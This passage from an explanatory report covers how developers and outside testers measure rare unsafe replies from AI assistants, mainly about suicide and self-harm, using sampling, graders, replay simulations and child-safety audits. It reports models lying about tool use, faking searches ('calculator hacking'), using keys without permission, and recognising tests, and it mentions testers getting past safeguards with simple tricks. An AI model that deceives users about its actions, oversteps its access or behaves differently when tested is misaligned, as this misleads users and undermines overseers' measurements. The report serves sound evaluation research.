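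The estimates also depend heavily on wording. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer, but the estimate rose to 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. The exact size of such jumps is uncertain because the lowest estimates are far below what 10,000 direct samples could confirm, but direct sampling supports the finding that wording matters. With 100 responses per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests as originally worded and to 61% in their worst rewording.

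A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about a whole service. The example developer would have to average estimates for many wordings, weighted by how often real users write each one.

### When the unsafe model misses a failure

Importance sampling goes wrong when the unsafe version rarely produces a failure that the released model does produce. If the unsafe version in the example gave answer B only 1 time in 100,000, B would be missing from the 1,000 draws in 99% of experiments, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, B would appear with a weight of 1, and the estimate would be about 50 times too high. The average over many experiments would still be exactly right, but that doesn't help a developer who runs only one.

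Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this problem by retraining the unsafe version's weights in stages, penalizing concentration on a few easy routes to the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could work out independently. The simplest events depended on whether particular tokens appeared. For those with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

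That is impressive for events so rare, but the models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards, and a token is much easier to define than a dangerous reply. Yang and colleagues also stress that steady weights among the failures a tester has seen can't prove that the sample represents the unseen ones.

Importance sampling deliberately produces hundreds of severe failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be dangerous. A developer can probably contain this risk for an assistant that only writes text, but it would be harder with an agent that can send email or delete files.

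### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples, to make one kind of failure rarer. If this works, the failure may become too rare to measure directly. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, run the fine-tuning backward to estimate the failure rate.

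**Amplify.** Call the model before fine-tuning *M* and after it *N*. For each possible next token *u*, the method calculates

ln *p*_α(*u*) = ln *p*_M(*u*) + α × [ln *p*_M(*u*) − ln *p*_N(*u*)] + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go past the earlier model in the unsafe direction, where failures become common.

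If α is too high, nearly every response fails and the failure rate stops rising. To avoid this, the method tries a range of α values and measures how far the model's output moves from *M*'s at each one, without grading any responses. It then uses these measurements to pick an α where the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to be rising in a straight line.

**Estimate.** The tester grades about 1,000 responses at that point. For each failing response, the tester uses the token probabilities to calculate how quickly the response becomes more likely as α rises. The average of these rates is the slope of the line. The tester then extends the line back to the fine-tuned model to estimate its failure rate.

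Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses fail at α = 4 and the slope is 1.8. The fine-tuned model is five steps away, so its estimated failure rate is 0.1 × e^(−1.8 × 5), or about 1 in 81,000. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate would be about 1 in 30,000, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate nearly threefold.

Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with security mistakes in short pieces of code. They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which took more than 100,000 responses. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4.

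One especially informative miss came from a task to write a function that converts a file from one format to another without running malicious code hidden in it. Direct sampling found 8 failures in 100,000 responses. ALE's estimate was about 1 in 100,000, roughly eight times too low, and two versions of importance sampling were 18 and 24 times too low. The fine-tuning had taught the model to open files with a safe command instead of an unsafe one. But all eight failing responses used the safe command, and they failed the test because they mishandled the error that a malicious file causes. Reversing the fine-tuning mostly brought back other failures.

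At an earlier stage of the same fine-tuning, ALE's estimate was within 14% of the direct count, but this looks like luck because none of the amplified failures matched the programs that had really failed. ALE also has a rule against giving an estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail. Without the rule, two further estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, but Reichherzer and colleagues added it after they had the direct counts for that task. The rule still needs testing on new cases, and on failures that a program can't grade as easily as code.

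### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | What it assumes | How a wrong estimate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting, with the rule of three | Ordinary use of the model | Tests are independent and resemble real use, with no assumption about the tail | More failures in real use than the bound allows |
| Extrapolating from the worst prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | The highest scores stay on a straight line, and the test includes the kinds of prompt that fail most | The worst prompts in a larger set lie off the line |
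| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's internals | The unsafe version produces every important form of the failure | A few responses carry most of the weight, or repeated runs disagree. A missing form may not show at all |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning | The logarithm of the failure rate changes steadily between the amplified and the fine-tuned model | Reweighting the same responses gives a different answer, though both can be wrong |

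The last two methods are mainly for developers and people who study open models, since companies rarely give outsiders this much access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose internals are hidden, but its experiments cover only responses that are far too long or repetitive.

### Failures nobody foresaw

All three shortcuts require a failure that someone has already described. The tester needs a grader for it, and the last two shortcuts also need a way to make it more common. The example assistant could begin encouraging users to hide suicide plans from their families when nobody had written a standard against that. An unsafe version built to describe suicide methods might never do it, and even an accurate estimate of how often the assistant describes suicide methods would not include the new failure.

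Direct testing has a modest advantage in detecting unexpected forms of failure. Responses drawn at random from the released model contain every form of failure in its true proportion, at least for the prompts in the test, so a person who reads them may notice a failure that no standard covers. The upper confidence bound also holds for any failure the grader can recognize, however unusual its form. By contrast, Reichherzer and colleagues note that the 95% intervals around their estimates from amplified responses cannot cover forms of failure absent from the batch. In the file-conversion task, the interval around ALE's estimate did not include the directly counted rate.

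The shortcuts are more useful for showing that an assistant is over a limit than that it is under one. Suppose importance sampling over a wide range of prompts puts the example assistant's rate of critical failures at 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times its limit. The developer can check this with 300,000 ordinary tests rather than 30 million, because if the estimate is right, they have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. An estimate of 1 in 20 million would be a reason for optimism, but the developer would still need the 30 million tests, or a great deal of evidence from real use, to rule out a form of failure that the unsafe version never produced.

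## Measuring the rate in real conversations

Once the example assistant is in use, its users supply the messages, but the developer still has to find out which responses failed. At one minute per response, reading a single week's 5 million responses about suicide or self-harm would take about 2,000 people working full-time. Developers therefore use AI models for most of the grading, but a grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the actual failures.

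### False alarms and missed failures

*Sensitivity* is the share of failures that a grader catches, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Suppose the example developer's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Both are optimistic assumptions, given how often clinicians disagree about such responses.

| | Messages about suicide or self-harm | All messages |
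|---|---|---|
| Responses graded in a week | 5 million | 10 billion |
| True failures | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True failures the grader flags | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Acceptable responses it flags | About 5,000 | About 10 million |
| Share of flags that are true failures | 47% | 1 in 2,200 |

A developer that counted every flag as a failure would report about 9,500 failures a week in the first case, nearly twice the true number, and about 10 million in the second.

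It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the grader is. The share of responses that the grader flags is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate in the 5 million relevant messages is 0.19%, so the true rate is (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 1 in 1,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

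The formula becomes unstable when failures are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. Here the developer subtracts a false alarm rate of 0.1% from a flag rate of 0.19%, so a small error in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the result. If the developer believed the specificity was 99.8%, the formula would give a negative failure rate.

The developer has to estimate the grader's specificity from responses that people have labeled. Suppose people label 10,000 responses as acceptable and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them. The grader's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which means the assistant's failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 630. The developer would need nearly 400,000 labels to estimate the failure rate to within about a tenth of its value.

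Critical failures, in which the assistant describes a method of suicide, are rarer still. If the developer met its limit of 26 a year, the grader would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every critical failure it caught. The correction is useless at that rate. People could still read the 5,000 or so responses that the grader wrongly flags each week, along with the failures it catches, but they would not see the tenth of failures that it misses.

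### Certifying a model with an imperfect grader

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for this uncertainty when the question is whether a failure rate is below a limit. People label a small set of responses, and the grader labels the same set, which gives estimates of its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. The grader then labels a much larger set alone. The method converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

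limit on flags = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × limit on failures

This applies the earlier correction in reverse. The method then lowers the limit on flags by a margin that covers chance error in both sets of labels, so that a model at or above the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

One of their simulations uses a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the grader. Suppose 25 of the 100 human-labeled responses are failures, and the grader is right 90% of the time about both failures and acceptable responses. The limit on flags is then 30%, which the margin lowers to 25%, so a model would typically need a true failure rate below about 19% to pass. Almost all of the margin comes from the small human-labeled set, so having the grader label millions more responses would barely help.

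Feng and colleagues tested the method on models that classify toxic comments and on a chatbot's answers. With a good grader, it identified more of the models that were truly under the limit than human labels alone did. *Prediction-powered inference*, a family of methods that uses the grader's labels to make an estimate based on human labels more precise, usually did even better, but it reveals less about how the grader errs.

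A 25% limit is far higher than 1 in 1,000. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the grader is worth using, and the example developer's grader does not meet it. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is half that, the developer would do better to ignore the grader and rely on the human labels, unless it could raise the grader's specificity from 99.9% to about 99.98%. Measuring how often the grader raises false alarms requires people to label so many responses that they might as well count the failures directly. The condition is only a rough guide, because the method's approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and the method assumes the human labels are correct.

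### Sampling where failures are likely

*Stratified sampling* gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate from the same number of human labels. The developer divides conversations into groups by how risky they look, has people label a larger share of the risky ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of traffic. Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's possible responses.

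The example developer could use its grader to form the groups and pay people to label 10,000 responses a week.

| | Flagged by the grader | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a week | 9,495 | 4,990,505 |
| True failures among them | 4,500 | 500 |
| Responses people label | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Messages each label stands for | 9.5 | 555 |
| Failures people should expect to find | 474 | 0.9 |

If people found 474 failures in the first group and one in the second, the developer would estimate 4,500 + 555, or about 5,055 failures. Such estimates would typically be off by about 550. With 10,000 messages drawn at random from all 5 million, the typical error would be about 1,600, and the sample would have to be more than eight times as large to reduce the error to 550. The developer also doesn't need to know the grader's accuracy, because people label both groups, so a bad grader only makes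 the estimate less precise.

This method is weakest for responses that the grader didn't flag. There is a 41% chance that people would find no failures among the 9,000 unflagged responses, and even then the grader could be missing up to about 1,700 failures a week. Failures are much harder to measure in messages that the developer's software never recognized as being about suicide. If people labeled 10,000 of the other 9.995 billion messages and found no failures, the upper confidence bound would be 3 million failures a week. The developer has to look for these failures in other ways, such as reading user complaints and messages that the software only just excluded.

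### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All of this measures an assistant that people are already using. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses real conversations to estimate a new model's failure rates before release. The method has five steps:

1. Draw messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
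2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of failure, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is what sets the method apart from an ordinary test score, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

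The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had done.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

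### How good the forecasts were

The first comparison was with *Challenging Prompts*, OpenAI's collection of real messages that had drawn bad responses from earlier models. When the real rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between versions, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%), close to chance. When smaller changes were included, the gap narrowed to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

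Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
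| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

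Across all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were closer in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 11 categories, and the forecasts were closer in 8 of those but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly inevitable, since "no change" is a good forecast when little changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. In all three categories nearest to the example assistant's problem (self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance), the old rate was the better forecast.

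The researchers registered their forecasts publicly and disclosed that they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors that had made the method look better than it was.

These are absolute failure rates for real traffic, unlike the relative improvements that OpenAI published in October 2025. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the example assistant would give 370,000 unsafe responses about self-harm a week instead of 5,000. But the rates are not corrected for the graders' mistakes. A grader with a specificity of 99.996% would wrongly flag about 4 in 100,000 safe responses, enough to account for GPT-5.4's entire rate. The true rate could also be higher if the grader missed many failures.

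### Failures the simulation can't see

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI's summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) puts the practical boundary for such simulations at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The example assistant's failures about suicide occur once in 2 million messages, a tenth of that rate. The assistant's limit for critical failures works out to 1 in 20 billion messages.

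Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. If the example developer replayed 1 million messages about suicide or self-harm instead of 1 million random ones, it could expect about 1,000 failures, 10 of them critical. That would be plenty to measure the present rates, but confirming that the critical failure rate meets its limit would still take 30 million messages. Even a very large replay would miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in new ways, because the replayed conversations come from users of the old model.

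The simulation also regenerates only one response per conversation. If a new model tended to encourage a user's delusion gradually over 40 messages, the replay would show only its reply to a conversation the user had with the old model. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they measured rates for individual responses, which can also miss failures that develop gradually.

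### What public conversations can add

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Although the WildChat conversations were collected in 2023 and 2024, the forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time.

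*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the paper's WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, so it provides little evidence about long conversations. People who know that their chats will be published may also avoid sensitive subjects, so WildChat may not represent conversations about suicide well.

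### Hard prompts and real traffic

System cards mostly report scores on deliberately difficult prompts. The figures from Williams and colleagues let readers compare these scores with results from real use. The table covers unsafe responses about self-harm.

| Model | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
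| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

In the self-harm category, GPT-5.4 failed about 350 times as often on the hard prompts as in real traffic. Much of that gap exists because most real messages have nothing to do with self-harm. The changes between versions are more informative. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts rose by about two-fifths, while the rate in real traffic hardly moved. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the hard-prompt rate fell by 72% and the real-traffic rate by 26%. In another category, help with nonviolent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 in real traffic.

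OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again warns that scores on hard prompts aren't meant to show how often the model fails in ordinary traffic. The tests also leave out the extra safeguards around the model in ChatGPT. Hard prompts are still useful because they produce dozens of failures for a developer to study where ordinary traffic might produce one. But to apply a limit on real failures, the developer has to measure them in real conversations.

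### How later system cards used the simulation

In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, OpenAI reported hard-prompt scores for its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with forecasts of how often it would fail with real users. OpenAI expected about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 responses. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. In difficult simulated conversations about mental health, bad responses fell from 18% to 0.9%, so a reader who saw only those results would expect a much larger improvement than OpenAI forecast for real users.

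OpenAI also tested the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. For disallowed content, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. The fifth step, comparing the forecast with what happened, was therefore missing. OpenAI said it would make this comparison a priority for future cards.

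OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to AI agents. On 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as using a password or key without permission, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety for the public.

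The results also suggest that such simulations may not stay realistic. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this would not exclude tasks in which a model recognized the test without writing that down.

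### What other developers publish

Anthropic's closest equivalent comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. This is an absolute rate from real use, but it measures a risk to the user rather than how often Claude broke Anthropic's rules. It also depends on AI graders. A grader with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, which is more than the whole reported rate, so the figure means little without evidence that the graders' specificity was higher.

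Google and Meta have measured rare violations on social media for years. Meta has reviewers label a sample of views to estimate how often people on Facebook see posts that break its rules. YouTube, which Google owns, publishes a similar "violative view rate" for videos. Both companies count views because a harmful post that nobody sees does little damage. Neither measure covers their assistants, Gemini and Meta AI, and no comparable rates seem to be public. The sampling methods would carry over to assistants fairly easily, but a private chat has only one viewer, so nobody else can report a bad response.

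### Rates that change from week to week

A failure rate can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes tended to come with new models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, and some from changes in what people ask about.

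A developer that compares the week before a release with the week after it could therefore credit the new model with an improvement that would have happened anyway. It can avoid this by randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same weeks. It can also replay the same conversations with both models, as OpenAI does.

Changes to the grader are easier to overlook. If the example developer improved its grader's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%, the weekly number of flags would fall from about 9,500 to 7,000, even though the assistant failed just as often. As with a change of definition, the developer should publish results from the old and new graders on the same conversations. It should also check each new grader against the same fixed set of human-labeled responses.

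### Conversations the developer can't sample

OpenAI sampled ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and automatically removed identifying details from the rest. These protections are reasonable, but the exclusions mean the measured rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

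The conversations a developer cannot sample may differ from the rest in ways that affect the failure rate. Someone who wants to talk about suicide, for example, has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data. Suppose a fifth of the example assistant's messages about suicide came from people the developer could not sample, and the assistant failed them three times as often, perhaps because it had no earlier conversations to draw on. If the developer measured a rate of 1 in 1,000 among the others, the true rate would be about 1 in 700. A larger sample of the same users would not reveal the difference.

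The developer could run its grader on the excluded conversations and keep only the totals, if its promises to users allowed that. Because no person would read the messages, no one could check the flags, about half of which would be false alarms with this grader.

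## Checking a developer's figures from outside

A developer can sample most of its traffic, but parents, journalists and regulators see none of it. They have to judge a failure rate that the developer calculated from private conversations, using its own grader and a standard it wrote.

### A checklist for a published rate

An outsider needs six facts to interpret a failure rate. The table applies them to OpenAI's October 2025 claim that failing responses about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common.

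| What to look for | Why it matters | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | A wider definition can multiply the rate | Responses that "do not fully comply" with internal guides, which the post describes only in outline |
| Denominator | Harmless traffic dilutes the rate | Nothing for this claim |
| Sampling rule | The conversations left out may be the worst | No dates, sample size or exclusions |
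| Grader accuracy | False alarms can outnumber real failures | Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but there is no sensitivity or specificity for the automated graders |
| Confidence bound | A small sample can look good by luck | None |
| Model version | Evidence about one model may not apply to the next | An updated GPT-5, compared with the version released on August 15, 2025 |

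Only the last row is complete. Even there, OpenAI was also introducing other safeguards when it observed the drop, so the new model may not account for all of it.

The missing figures for the grader's accuracy could change the result a lot. Suppose the grader's flags fell by 65%, from 200 to 70 per 100,000 responses. If the grader caught every real failure and 50 of the flags were false alarms both times, real failures fell from 150 to 20, or by 87%. If instead there were no false alarms, but the grader caught 90% of the old model's failures and only 45% of the new one's because the new model fails in subtler ways, real failures fell from 222 to 156, or by 30%.

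Relative claims are also hard to combine. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, an older model. The October update then cut them by another 65%. Combining the two reductions suggests a total drop of about 74% since GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found a drop of 39%. All three figures may be correct, since they come from different conversations and graders, but a reader can't tell which is closest to what users experienced.

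The rates Williams and colleagues published in 2026 do much better on this checklist, although OpenAI did not correct them for the graders' mistakes.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had just tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 in total. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

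The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the full report from the group's testing arm, describes the design. For the part about crises, three psychiatrists read 390 mental health prompts and decided before testing that 201 should be answered with a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

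| What the response to those 201 prompts did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed about 26% of the referrals after the launch. With 201 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 33%. The drop in the referral rate from 77% to 74% is too small to mean much, while the ten-point drop in hotlines is harder to explain by chance. But the two rounds were weeks apart, and the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The institute also did not calculate how often its graders agreed with each other.

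Most of these misses were not dangerous instructions, since ChatGPT generally refused to describe methods of self-harm or to write plans for restricting food. The example assistant's developer would grade many of them as minor failures because they resemble omitting a crisis line. The institute is much stricter. It required a 95% success rate in detecting each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some crisis resource 88% of the time both before and after the launch.

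The testers also tested when OpenAI alerts parents. On more than a dozen new accounts, they wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, so OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the result. Four alerts did arrive during the weeks of other testing, two of them hours or days after the first serious message.

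OpenAI has a stronger answer on age. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and even wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its software can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and that it adds weaker protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show whether ChatGPT would have switched the accounts, though two weeks is a long time to leave a 13-year-old with only the weaker protections.

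OpenAI rejected the findings as a whole, telling Fried that they did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice and that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the test period. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) adds that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. This conflict of interest would more naturally push the group towards a kinder rating.

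### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 41%

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful content online, published *Safety Not Found*. CCDH researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful. When they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, the share rose to 82%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) lists some of the worst replies, including ways to self-harm, household items that can be used as poison, and a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old. The article doesn't include a reply from OpenAI or the sample size, which a reader would need to calculate a margin of error for the 41%.

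For an earlier CCDH test, reported in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. They sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software use the model directly, and rated 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their similarity *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 1,200 responses give as much information as about 114 independent ones. This raises the margin of error from 3 percentage points to 9. The API also bypasses some of the protections in the ChatGPT app, so the test measures the model better than it measures the product teenagers use. OpenAI said at the time that its work on such conversations was ongoing, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and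 suicide*.

CCDH has also tested what happens when a user complains, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. They had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. OpenAI excludes conversations with that setting off from the samples it uses to calculate its published failure rates, so a complaint may be its best chance of learning about a failure in one of them.

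### Why a high test result and a low traffic rate can both be right

OpenAI's graders found 3.7 unsafe responses about self-harm per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, or 0.0037%. CCDH's figure of 41% is about 11,000 times higher, but both could be true of the same assistant. If 9 in every 100,000 messages were like CCDH's prompts, and the assistant failed on 41% of those and no others, its overall rate would be 3.7 per 100,000. That share is plausible because OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 50 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking, and fewer than a fifth of those would have to resemble CCDH's prompts.

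The two figures describe different models, users and standards, so the calculation shows only that they are compatible. CCDH can't tell how many children write such messages, and OpenAI's rate doesn't show what happens to those who do.

Testers can also differ from typical users in how long they chat. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's figures for average use and for long sessions, which less than 2% of teenagers extend past three hours straight. A tester who discusses suicide for an hour is therefore unlike the average teenager. But the few who talk for hours may be the ones most at risk, and short tests can miss what happens to them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots handled brief exchanges about mental health well and got much worse in long ones.

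OpenAI's answer about hotlines does not settle the dispute either, because the number of hotlines shown to teenagers can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it offers hotlines to people who don't need them. In the Common Sense test, ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the psychiatrists thought needed none. Meanwhile, the share of depression prompts for which it gave a hotline fell from 63% to 3%.

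The most useful figure would be the failure rate among real teenagers in crisis, as judged by people the developer did not choose. Obtaining it would take little work. Suppose 5% of the example assistant's messages about suicide come from known teenagers, which is 250,000 a week. Outside clinicians could read a random 3,000 of the replies in about 50 hours, at one minute each. If they found no serious failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. The obstacle is privacy, because outsiders would have to read teenagers' most sensitive conversations, or at least versions with the identifying details removed.

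### The call for proof

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, argued in the New York Times on October 28, 2025, that the public should not have to take the company's word. OpenAI had published its estimates of users in distress the day before. Sam Altman had recently said that the company had mitigated serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would relax some restrictions. Adler wanted proof of the mitigation, and pointed out that the new estimates came without figures for earlier months, so nobody could see whether things were improving. He asked OpenAI to publish such numbers regularly, as social media companies do.

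Publishing a fixed set of measures on a fixed schedule would make it harder for an AI company to announce only good news, though the company would still be evaluating itself. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a post in which Adler warned that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

Companies have reasonable grounds for caution about publishing their failure figures, but these are better arguments for requiring every developer to publish than for letting them all stay silent. Measurements of rare conversations are unstable, and journalists misread them. A developer that publishes its failures also gives evidence to people who are suing it, and it looks less safe than a competitor that publishes nothing.

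OpenAI has since promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work but has not committed to any particular measure. The emphasis is on preventing violence, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*), so the report may contain little about suicide.

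The announcement shows why the choice of measures matters. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September but, as Rijo notes, gave no figure for earlier quarters and no number of users or conversations behind the total. A rise in referrals next year could mean more threats, better detection or a lower threshold for making referrals.

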